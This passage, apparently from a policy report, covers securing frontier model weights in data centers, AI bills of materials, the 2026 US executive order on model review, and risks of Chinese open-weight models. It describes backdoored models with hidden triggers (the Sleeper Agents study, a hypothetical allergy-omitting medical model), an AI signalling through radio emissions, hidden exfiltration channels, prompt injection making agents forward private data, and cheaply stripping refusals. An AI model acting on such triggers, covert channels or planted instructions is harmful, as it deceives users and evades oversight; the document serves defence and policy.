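The proposed network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It may join several sites, including offices, over encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. No part of the network serves the public, so a company that sells access to a protected model would need a different design for that service.

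This network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Machines may work directly with protected weights only inside an enclave, so work such as training, answering requests and studying the model's internals happens there. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and engineers may not write and try out code there interactively. Research experiments that the AI designs run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges. The authors hope this will let researchers keep most of their speed while the weights stay behind a much stricter barrier.

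### Nine days or two and a half years

Each enclave has a hardware cap on outgoing data, like the one RAND proposed for SL4, to limit theft even if the software defenses fail and nobody notices.

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it out of the data center would take about nine days at 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections, and about two and a half years at 100 kilobits a second.

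Useful work has to leave through the same opening. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobits a second carries roughly 3,100 tokens. If each running copy of the model writes 100 tokens a second, the enclave could send out the complete output of only 31 copies. The table adds a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters at one byte each:

| Outbound limit | Time to steal 1 trillion parameters | Time to steal 30 billion parameters | Tokens that can leave per second |
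|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 7 hours | 312,500 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 3 days | 31,250 |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 28 days | 3,125 |

The SL5 Standard doesn't set a specific bandwidth limit. Thiergart and colleagues write that each organization should calibrate the limit to its model and its attackers, and they list the specific thresholds among their open questions. A developer could base the limit on how long the model needs to stay secret. If it is willing to lose the trillion-parameter model after seven months, about the average gap between American and Chinese models, the limit would be roughly 435 kilobits a second. A model that could help someone build a weapon would need a much lower limit, because it would still be dangerous after a rival catches up.

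The paper suggests that the enclave could save bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning before sending an answer, combining many results into one, or sending only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside write the code. These methods would help a lot, since a model often writes far more reasoning than answer. Ordinary text also compresses well.

The authors acknowledge that the rule works only while the model is much larger than the output people need from it. It protects small models poorly, and a thief who stores each weight in half a byte would halve all the times in the table, with some loss of quality. The rule does almost nothing to protect ideas, because a page describing a new training method is a few thousand bytes and would take less than a second to send, even at the slowest of these limits.

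### Training at more than one site

Each weight enclave must be within a single facility. Enclaves at different sites must not connect directly to each other, and any transfer that exceeds the outbound limit must be made on encrypted drives.

This conflicts with how developers are building. A single site often can't get enough power or cooling for the largest training runs, so companies link several. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber to train one model together. During this training, the sites repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the model's weights. An uncompressed set of gradients is about as large as the model. At 10 megabits a second, one exchange of a terabyte would take nine days.

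A courier would be faster, since a one-terabyte drive delivered daily carries as much data as a connection of 93 megabits a second. Guards can also count the drives. But if each training step takes ten seconds, the sites would complete 8,640 steps between deliveries. Researchers have trained models across sites that synchronize only every few hundred steps. With thousands of steps between exchanges, the sites' copies of the model would drift apart, and combining them might undo much of what each had learned.

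Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest getting around this by synchronizing once a day during reinforcement learning, when the model attempts tasks and learns from the successful attempts. Each site can generate attempts on its own for a long time. They concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to replace the drives.

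Until someone answers that question, the rule pushes a developer toward one very large campus. That makes the weights easier to guard, but the whole training program then depends on one substation and one local grid. The developer can still send copies of the weights to other enclaves by courier, so if the campus burned down, it would keep the model but lose the ability to train at the same scale.

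### Walls, chips and people

The construction rules come from the US government's requirements for rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier without windows. People enter one at a time through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. No one may bring in phones, other wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaving, and separate power equipment prevents anyone from learning about the work by monitoring the building's electricity use.

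Racks that process protected weights need their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for this. Foreign spies could intercept the hardware's radio emissions, and an advanced AI model might learn to vary those emissions to send messages. They list whether the full rating is necessary as an open question.

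Most rooms built to these rules hold desks and safes. A data center needs thick power cables and large cooling pipes, and the builder has to protect every hole they make in the barrier. The paper predicts that AI data centers will need an updated version of the rules.

Accelerators have to protect the model even if an intruder controls the server that holds them. Part of this protection is attestation, a cryptographic proof of a device's identity and software. When an accelerator starts, it records a fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Before another machine sends the model's weights to the accelerator, it checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved one. If someone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the machine does not send the weights.

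The security company Irregular describes attestation as a way to confirm that a program doesn't copy or leak confidential data. That holds only if someone has already examined the program, because attestation proves which code is running but can't prove that the code is safe. Even with approved code, an intruder might extract data by running several harmless operations in a particular order, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The chip could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the developer could merge operations into larger blocks and check that no combination of blocks leaks data.

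Commercial chips also fall short in other ways. The paper calls for the accelerator to isolate its memory and verify code by itself, but Nvidia's Blackwell relies on a protected area in the server's main processor for both. Nvidia's security model also excludes physical attacks on the chip. These protections have to be in the design before production starts, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its supplier soon.

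The task force defines five sensitivity levels for staff, from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the long questionnaire that the government uses for security clearances. At the third level, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they also announce their travel, and interviewers talk to them and their references. The fifth adds restrictions that apply after they leave the company. Only people at this level may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times.

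A company can copy the government's vetting form, but it lacks government investigators' access to records. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and think developers may need classified contracts or new legal authority to do better. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor people. AI companies employ many foreign citizens, and nobody has settled how to vet them to the same standard.

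Supplier checks are more conventional. The company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, passes its requirements down to their subcontractors, and inspects important parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, it tests whether a sample of them reject unsigned firmware and block the server from accessing their memory. A flaw added during manufacturing could still defeat all of these measures, because every other protection depends on the hardware.

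Version 0.1 also treats training data as part of the supply chain. All outside data first goes to a separate staging area, where software scans it for hidden attacks and people review what the software flags. According to version 0.1, however, the best available detectors don't work against sophisticated attackers, and it is uncertain whether research will fix this. A data center could therefore follow every rule in the document and still train a poisoned model.

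### Secure data centers that serve users

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a data center that would run trained models at SL5 and answer requests from outside. This would let intelligence analysts and emergency dispatchers use the models, not just the developer.

RAND's design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. Typically one side has a light source and the other has a sensor, so no software error can make data flow backward. Requests and answers use separate diodes, so engineers can concentrate their checks on two narrow paths.

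RAND also calls for formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a component does what its specification requires and nothing else. Such proofs are laborious for large programs, so RAND wants small, purpose-built components with as few features as possible, checked from the first concept down to the circuit.

| | SL5 Standard | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Research, training and internal use | Running finished models for outside users |
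| Outside connections | None | A few one-way links |
| Main protection for the weights | A hard limit on outgoing data | Strict separation, one-way links and verified components |
| Software | New code arrives regularly, after tests and signing | Fixed |
| When it could exist | 2028 or 2029 | Construction could start now, with proven technology |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but its design in the last row reaches SL5 by limiting what the data center has to do. The data center has limited connectivity, fixed software and very few people with physical access. It also doesn't have to support research, which is the hardest thing to secure because the code changes all the time. These limits probably explain much of the difference in dates, although nobody has built either design, and RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes first.

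The same restrictions make the building unsuitable for a general chatbot. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An emergency service might accept a model that changes rarely, since its staff would have time to learn where it fails, but a software company that wants the latest model would not. The design wouldn't stop distillation, though the danger is smaller when the operator knows every customer.

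### What it costs to start early

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what compliance would cost, and no developer has published an estimate. Walls and doors would probably cost less than delays and slower repairs. If a company replaces $30 billion worth of accelerators after five years, they lose $6 billion in value a year, so a one-month delay in opening the data center costs $500 million. Each percentage point of working time lost to slower repairs costs another $60 million a year. Repairs would be slower because parts fail every day and each technician needs either the highest clearance or an escort who has it.

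Lost research time is harder to price. Inside an enclave, an engineer who wants to investigate a strange result can't run commands directly, because the code must first be tested and signed. If a ten-minute check then takes a day, engineers will skip some checks, including ones that would have found safety problems.

The argument for starting now is that some security features are difficult or impossible to add later. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the AI policy think tank IAPS points out that building security into a data center is simpler and less expensive than adding it afterward, and that some features can't be added at all, such as a shielded enclosure around running racks. IAPS also expects many data centers to be built outside the West, where foreign intelligence services could operate more easily.

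Companies on their own are likely to spend too little on security. IAPS argues that a developer suffers only part of the harm from a breach, which also affects national security and other companies. Nevo therefore proposed a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) suggested that the government require AI data centers that receive its help to meet existing security standards. For the most advanced sites, it named the Pentagon's strictest level for contractors and the requirements for high-impact federal cloud systems. Using these standards avoids waiting for NIST, but they have the same gaps as the catalog they come from.

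The argument against starting early is that the money may be wasted. Chip designs change every year or two. A company might finish a shielded campus and find that its next accelerators need different cooling, or that rivals have matched the model it meant to protect. Anthropic's concern about falling behind if it acts alone also applies.

The task force proposes that a developer pay now for a secure building, chip features and a vetting program, but postpone the rules that slow people down until its models justify them. This makes sense for the building and the chips, which take years to prepare. It is less convincing for the staff, since a company that loses researchers over the new restrictions can't easily replace them in six months. Developers could test the effect on staff by having one small team work under the full rules for a few months and measuring how much work it loses.

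### Who would check?

When a federal agency builds a secure room, a government official must accredit it. Under the SL5 Standard, this is done by the company's own chief security officer or site manager, whose employer would pay for a failed inspection. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification offers meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Private auditors already examine data centers for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, and they could learn to check vestibules, encryption devices and personnel files. But their usual method suits AI poorly because it relies on snapshots, while an AI data center's models, data and software change continuously, as Guo and Tomlinson explain. They want operators to automatically record who accessed the data and models, without slowing down the computing. Thiergart and colleagues similarly ask for continuous attestation, with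 logs that reveal any tampering. An auditor could review those records at any time instead of relying on what the operator shows during an announced visit.

Developers may not want auditors to see their traffic at all, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes giving auditors only hashes of it, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the data changes. Passive taps on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world would compute the hashes, and the developer would keep the data. The auditor could later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which would go to a separate facility that checks it without revealing the contents. A developer that had altered or hidden the data couldn't produce a match.

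A thief could still hide information in the timing of messages, in their headers or in the electrical signal, and a later check of the data wouldn't find it. The proposal therefore includes a gateway device that removes these hidden channels as traffic passes through. The gateway doesn't cover anything that leaves by another route, such as a drive in an employee's bag. Because the SL5 Standard relies heavily on couriers, an auditor would need to track the drives they carry as carefully as the cables.

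None of these checks shows whether the defenses would withstand the attack they are meant to stop. NIST's catalog does require organizations to test whether someone could smuggle data out, and the SL5 Standard keeps that requirement. But Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide how often to test and don't specify who should play the attacker. A private testing firm can imitate a criminal gang, but very few organizations could imitate a thousand experts with a billion dollars. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the NSA, which would have to reveal some of its methods to the company it tested.

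## Model transparency: who is told what

Three audiences want information about AI models for different reasons. Developers may have to trust some of them with details they would never publish, as a company does when it asks the NSA to test its defenses. A hospital or bank that buys AI software needs to know what the vendor built it from to tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects that software. A government wants to know what a model can do, especially whether it can break into computers. The public wants to know what risks a developer has found and what it has promised to do about them.

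It can be safer to share a test result with one audience and withhold it from another. If a government test shows that a model can attack the control software at water utilities, the developer and the utilities should hear about it immediately. Publishing the details before anyone has repaired the software would help attackers. But if nobody outside the government sees a result, a company choosing between two models can't learn that one of them is unsafe.

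| Audience | What it needs | What to keep from it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Components, versions, origins, known flaws | The weights of proprietary models, other customers' configurations |
| Government | Dangerous abilities, before release | Little, though a leak would expose the developer's secrets |
| Public | Risks, promises, serious incidents | Working attack methods, unrepaired flaws |

### An ingredient list for models

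Many software companies give customers a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds the models and data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cybersecurity agencies from seven large democracies, published the minimum such a list should contain. It has seven parts:

| Part | Typical entries |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the record, when and with which tool, and the author's digital signature |
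| System | The system's components, producer and version, and how data moves through it |
| Models | Each model's name, version, producer, license, training methods, hash and lineage |
| Datasets | Where the data came from, how the producer processed it, and whether it is sensitive |
| Infrastructure | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security | Protective measures, certifications and links to databases of known flaws |
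| Performance | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

When a flaw spreads from one model to others, the most important entry is lineage, which identifies the earlier model that a company distilled or fine-tuned to make the new one. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to suit it to a particular job.

The general rules for software still apply. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued in July with agencies from 13 other countries, calls for a new record with every version of a product. The record should include components inside other components, at every level. If it doesn't list the part with a newly reported flaw, a buyer should then be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect the product.

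That conclusion is safe only if the record is complete, so CISA also has rules about gaps. An author who can't tell who made a component should write that its provenance is unknown. Where other information is missing, the author should say whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. A buyer can reasonably treat the two differently, since a vendor that doesn't know its supplier may have a bigger problem than one protecting a trade secret.

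Neither document creates a legal duty. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers of digital products to include an ordinary software bill of materials in their technical documentation.

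Online services fit the scheme less well. A provider can change the model behind a chatbot several times a week without sending the customer anything to install. CISA warns that issuing a record for each change could overwhelm both provider and customer.

### Hashes, signatures and history

A buyer also needs to know that the record describes the file it actually received. The developer can make this possible in three steps:

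1. It computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's files.
2. It writes the fingerprint into the bill of materials.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.

The buyer computes the fingerprint (hash) of its copy, compares it with the one in the record, and uses the developer's public key to check the record's signature. If someone replaced the model during the download, the fingerprints won't match. If the attacker also rewrote the record, the signature check will fail. In model signing, the developer signs the model's files, or a list of their hashes, so the buyer can check them even without a bill of materials.

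A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since. Like attestation, it can't show that the file is safe. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will still sign it, and anyone who steals the signing key can sign any file.

A hash also cannot show where a model came from. Fine-tuning changes the hash completely, leaving no visible connection to the base model's hash, so somebody has to record the connection. A provenance record does this by naming the earlier model and its hash, and the next company in the chain does the same for its own product.

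A product's history is incomplete if any company in the chain fails to record its base model correctly. If nine out of ten companies record it correctly, a product four steps from the original model has only about a 66 percent chance of a complete history (0.9⁴).

### When the base model turns out to be compromised

Suppose a software company downloads version 2.1 of an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on clinical notes, and sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge summaries. Six months later, researchers discover that someone tampered with version 2.1 during training. Whenever a patient's notes contain a certain string of characters, the model leaves the patient's allergies out of its summary.

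A hospital's security officer searches its bills of materials for the hash of version 2.1. The search finds the discharge tool, whose record lists that hash for its predecessor. The officer can switch the tool off the same afternoon, call the company named in the record, and check whether any other product descends from the same model. Without these records, the officer would have to write to every vendor and hope each one knew which model its product had started from.

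| The hospital's question | Can the records answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which of our products descend from version 2.1? | Yes, if every company in the chain named its base |
| Did the vendor use the tampered file or a clean earlier one? | Yes, by the hash |
| Whom do we call? | Yes |
| Did fine-tuning remove the hidden behavior? | No |
| Has the tool already left out a patient's allergies? | No, the hospital needs its own logs |
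| Is anything else hidden in the weights? | No |

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove hidden harmful behavior from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through later safety training.

Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a trigger that nobody suspects. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. A tester who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Researchers have better methods than guessing, and Anthropic later detected models it had sabotaged itself by measuring their internal activity. Researchers don't yet know whether that would work on a model someone else had sabotaged in a different way.

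The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and wants companies to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. In this example, that would shorten the time between the researchers' announcement and the hospital's response, but it wouldn't help during the six months before the announcement.

The group also considered an entry for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the issue differently. The hospital would have found the entry useful, because a compromised tool that drafts text for a doctor to review is much less dangerous than one that can change a prescription.

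### The executive order of June 2, 2026

A list of components doesn't show how good a model is at hacking. The US government's main attempt to find out is Executive Order 14409. President Trump had planned to sign it in May but backed out because he worried it would weaken American companies' lead over China. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final order cut this to 30.

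The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities." They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. As written, the test covers only hacking skill, so a model that was dangerously good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

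The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with three options for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. It can also help the government choose those partners, who might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get access after the government and before everyone else.

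Early access could improve security because defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws. A bank that gets the model a month before criminals do can use that time to repair its software. The order also directed Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Because flaws can be found faster than anyone can fix them, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with companies that volunteer. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants don't duplicate work, confirms that the flaws are real, and helps decide which to repair first.

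Other parts of the order speed up the defense of federal computer systems and tell the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Still, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warned that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted partner status.

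### What the government has done since June

The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, was already operating when the administration announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury houses it, and the Pentagon and CISA help run it. Open-source software providers also take part, which matters because many commercial products include their code. There is good reason for Gold Eagle's secrecy, since a list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief.

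On June 26, before the voluntary review framework existed, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did so under pressure from the administration.

Officials presented the finished framework to invited companies on August 4, and the companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration didn't publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which exempts open models, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art."

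The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official said the fact that documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Smaller companies had the most reason to complain. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that companies that hadn't seen the framework might not volunteer because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing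 regime." The progressive Center for American Progress made the same criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for the text in August and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal or privileged documents. The exemption for classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August, unless the framework includes details of the classified threshold.

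Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them, and a hacker could learn which attacks a model performs well. It's harder to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing how a company applies for review or how the government chooses trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, 2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

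### A reported pause at CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, had been publishing some of its tests of AI models. On June 9, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the Journal's account. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked two senior White House officials to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Budd, 2026).

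The letter shows that a senator took the story seriously, but its source is the Journal article, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. The reported instruction isn't public. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, removed a web page announcing that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit new models to CAISI for testing, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The deletion doesn't show that the agreements ended. A congressional report in November cited NIST's findings on a Chinese model, so NIST has continued to assess at least some Chinese models.

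Budd argued that CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek helped companies avoid unsafe models. The NSA has more expertise in hacking than CAISI, but a software company with no security clearances can't read the NSA's classified results, so published evaluations may be the only government tests it sees.

### What the public learns in Europe and California

The AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Both require disclosure, but to different audiences:

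| | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| The public gets | A summary of the training data | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| The government gets | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
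| Business customers get | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits | The same reports as the public |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Europe requires developers to publish a rough account of the data that went into a model, but little about whether the model could help with a cyberattack. European regulators can see much more than the public, and they can require developers of the most capable models to test those models and reduce the risks. California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

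California's law also shows how a government can require openness without exposing secrets. A large developer's public framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

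Most incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that New York has also passed legislation on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to file information with its internet regulator, according to a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

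### Does disclosure go far enough?

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue over severe harm and required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. The weaker law that passed a year later relies mainly on disclosure.

Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so a detailed rule could lock in the wrong ones. Publishing a plan is a small burden for a large developer. Once the plan is public, researchers can criticize it, employees can report violations, and the state can impose fines.

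Critics answer that a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Outsiders also depend on what the company chooses to reveal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had seen that evidence, but its readers had to trust its judgment.

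Timing is a bigger weakness, because a California developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. This works for risks that people can respond to afterward, such as a chatbot that gives poor medical advice. But if a model can build working cyberattacks, hospitals and utilities need warning before criminals get the model. Early government access helps, but the US order lets developers decline it and gives the government no power to delay a release.

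According to Levi and colleagues, some commentators fear the order will lead to stricter regulation, while others consider a voluntary approach inadequate for the most dangerous models. The GPT-5.6 release gives both sides some support. Officials got a delay without a licensing law, but neither OpenAI nor anyone else had a published standard for judging whether the delay was justified. For models at that level, a limited power to delay release under published rules would be more predictable than private pressure and would protect people better than a report on release day.

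Even that power would be of little use against an open-weight model published abroad, which an American review of closed models would not cover. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) cited this finding, along with NIST's assessment that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

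### Chinese models in American products

The chairs' November report also concerns the risk that American companies are building products on Chinese models without anyone keeping track. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They looked at where the models came from, how the companies acquired them, and whether American alternatives were good enough, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

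The report has five main findings:

1. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track.
2. They choose these models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation from American models.
4. China deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent, with state support.
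5. The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

Open-weight models are the hard case for transparency because anyone can inspect the weights without learning where they came from. A company can run the model on its own servers, test it freely and alter it. But the weights file doesn't include the training data or identify who chose it, and nothing in the file prevents the next company from renaming the model.

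Cursor is an example. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's own flagship model, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the chairs' report. Someone with both models' weights can often detect that one was built on the other, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, but Cursor's customers didn't have Composer 2's weights. A bill of materials with the G7's lineage entry would have listed the base from the first day.

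Tracing every derivative of a model would be a huge job. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to the chairs' report, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading site over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because an engineer may download a model ten times without ever deploying it, and a company may serve millions of people from a single download.

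### Why companies choose them

In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) quoted its chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying the company used Qwen because it was "fast and cheap." Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on computers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.

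DoorDash told the committees that it had authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs for each. In July, the chairs acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that such models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customization. The best American open-weight model placed tenth in the ranking the chairs cite, behind six Chinese ones.

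Montgomery, who testified to Congress about data centers in April, is less sympathetic and says companies and utilities will ignore security to save money up front (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). That may be true of some, but running an open-weight model on American servers also has a security benefit. The customer's data doesn't have to go to the developer, and the developer can't switch off a copy the customer already has. According to the chairs' report, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

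### Is something hidden in the weights?

There is real but limited evidence of a hidden risk. The chairs cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. In one such test in 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found serious flaws in 19 percent of the code that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote, and in 27 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet.

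A programmer in Ohio might never see this effect, and an ordinary coding test wouldn't reveal it. But the effect doesn't prove sabotage, and CrowdStrike thought it more plausible that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the Communist Party's political line and had accidentally affected its coding too. Such a flaw is dangerous whether or not anyone intended it, though a deliberate one would probably be harder to find.

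Other tests have found ordinary weaknesses. In September 2025, CAISI reported that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. If a company used such an agent to read customers' emails, an email containing such instructions might cause it to forward private data. Buyers can test for this weakness and limit what the agent can do.

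The chairs also report that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut Zhipu's model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. This matters a great deal for cybercrime, but it is little evidence of whether Airbnb's customer service is safe. People can remove safeguards from American open-weight models as well.

None of these findings shows that a Chinese developer planted a secret trigger in a model. The chairs' report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published. Triggers are hard to find, so the lack of public proof is weak reassurance for a company that wants to use a model to control a power grid, though it is more reassuring for low-stakes uses such as summarizing restaurant complaints.

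The chairs compare these models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. DoorDash's experience suggests that most models would be easier to replace. It told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. The comparison fits better for a company that has lost track of which products contain the model, since it would have to find them all before replacing it.

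American companies that use Chinese models may also depend on the developers for future versions. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements, and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither step would stop a company from running a model it already uses, but the company might have to pay more for upgrades or fall behind without them.

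The chairs' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and systematic government evaluations of Chinese models. The first two would have exposed the origin of Composer 2. The evaluations could help DoorDash decide which of its 25 model families to keep, but only if the government publishes them. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them for the time being.

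## The hardware supply chain and its chokepoints

A company that replaces a Chinese model with an American one still depends on processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and, often, power equipment from China. This supply chain can face problems of resilience, when a war, export ban or shortage stops deliveries, and of integrity, when parts arrive with altered software or counterfeit chips. Solving one problem can worsen the other. For example, a data center owner who can't get a part from the usual supplier may buy it from a broker nobody has vetted.

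### From a refinery to a rack

A chokepoint is a supply-chain stage with so few suppliers that losing one stops or reduces production downstream. An accelerator passes through several chokepoints before it reaches a data center. The build times below are rough figures based on recent projects.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Main locations | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
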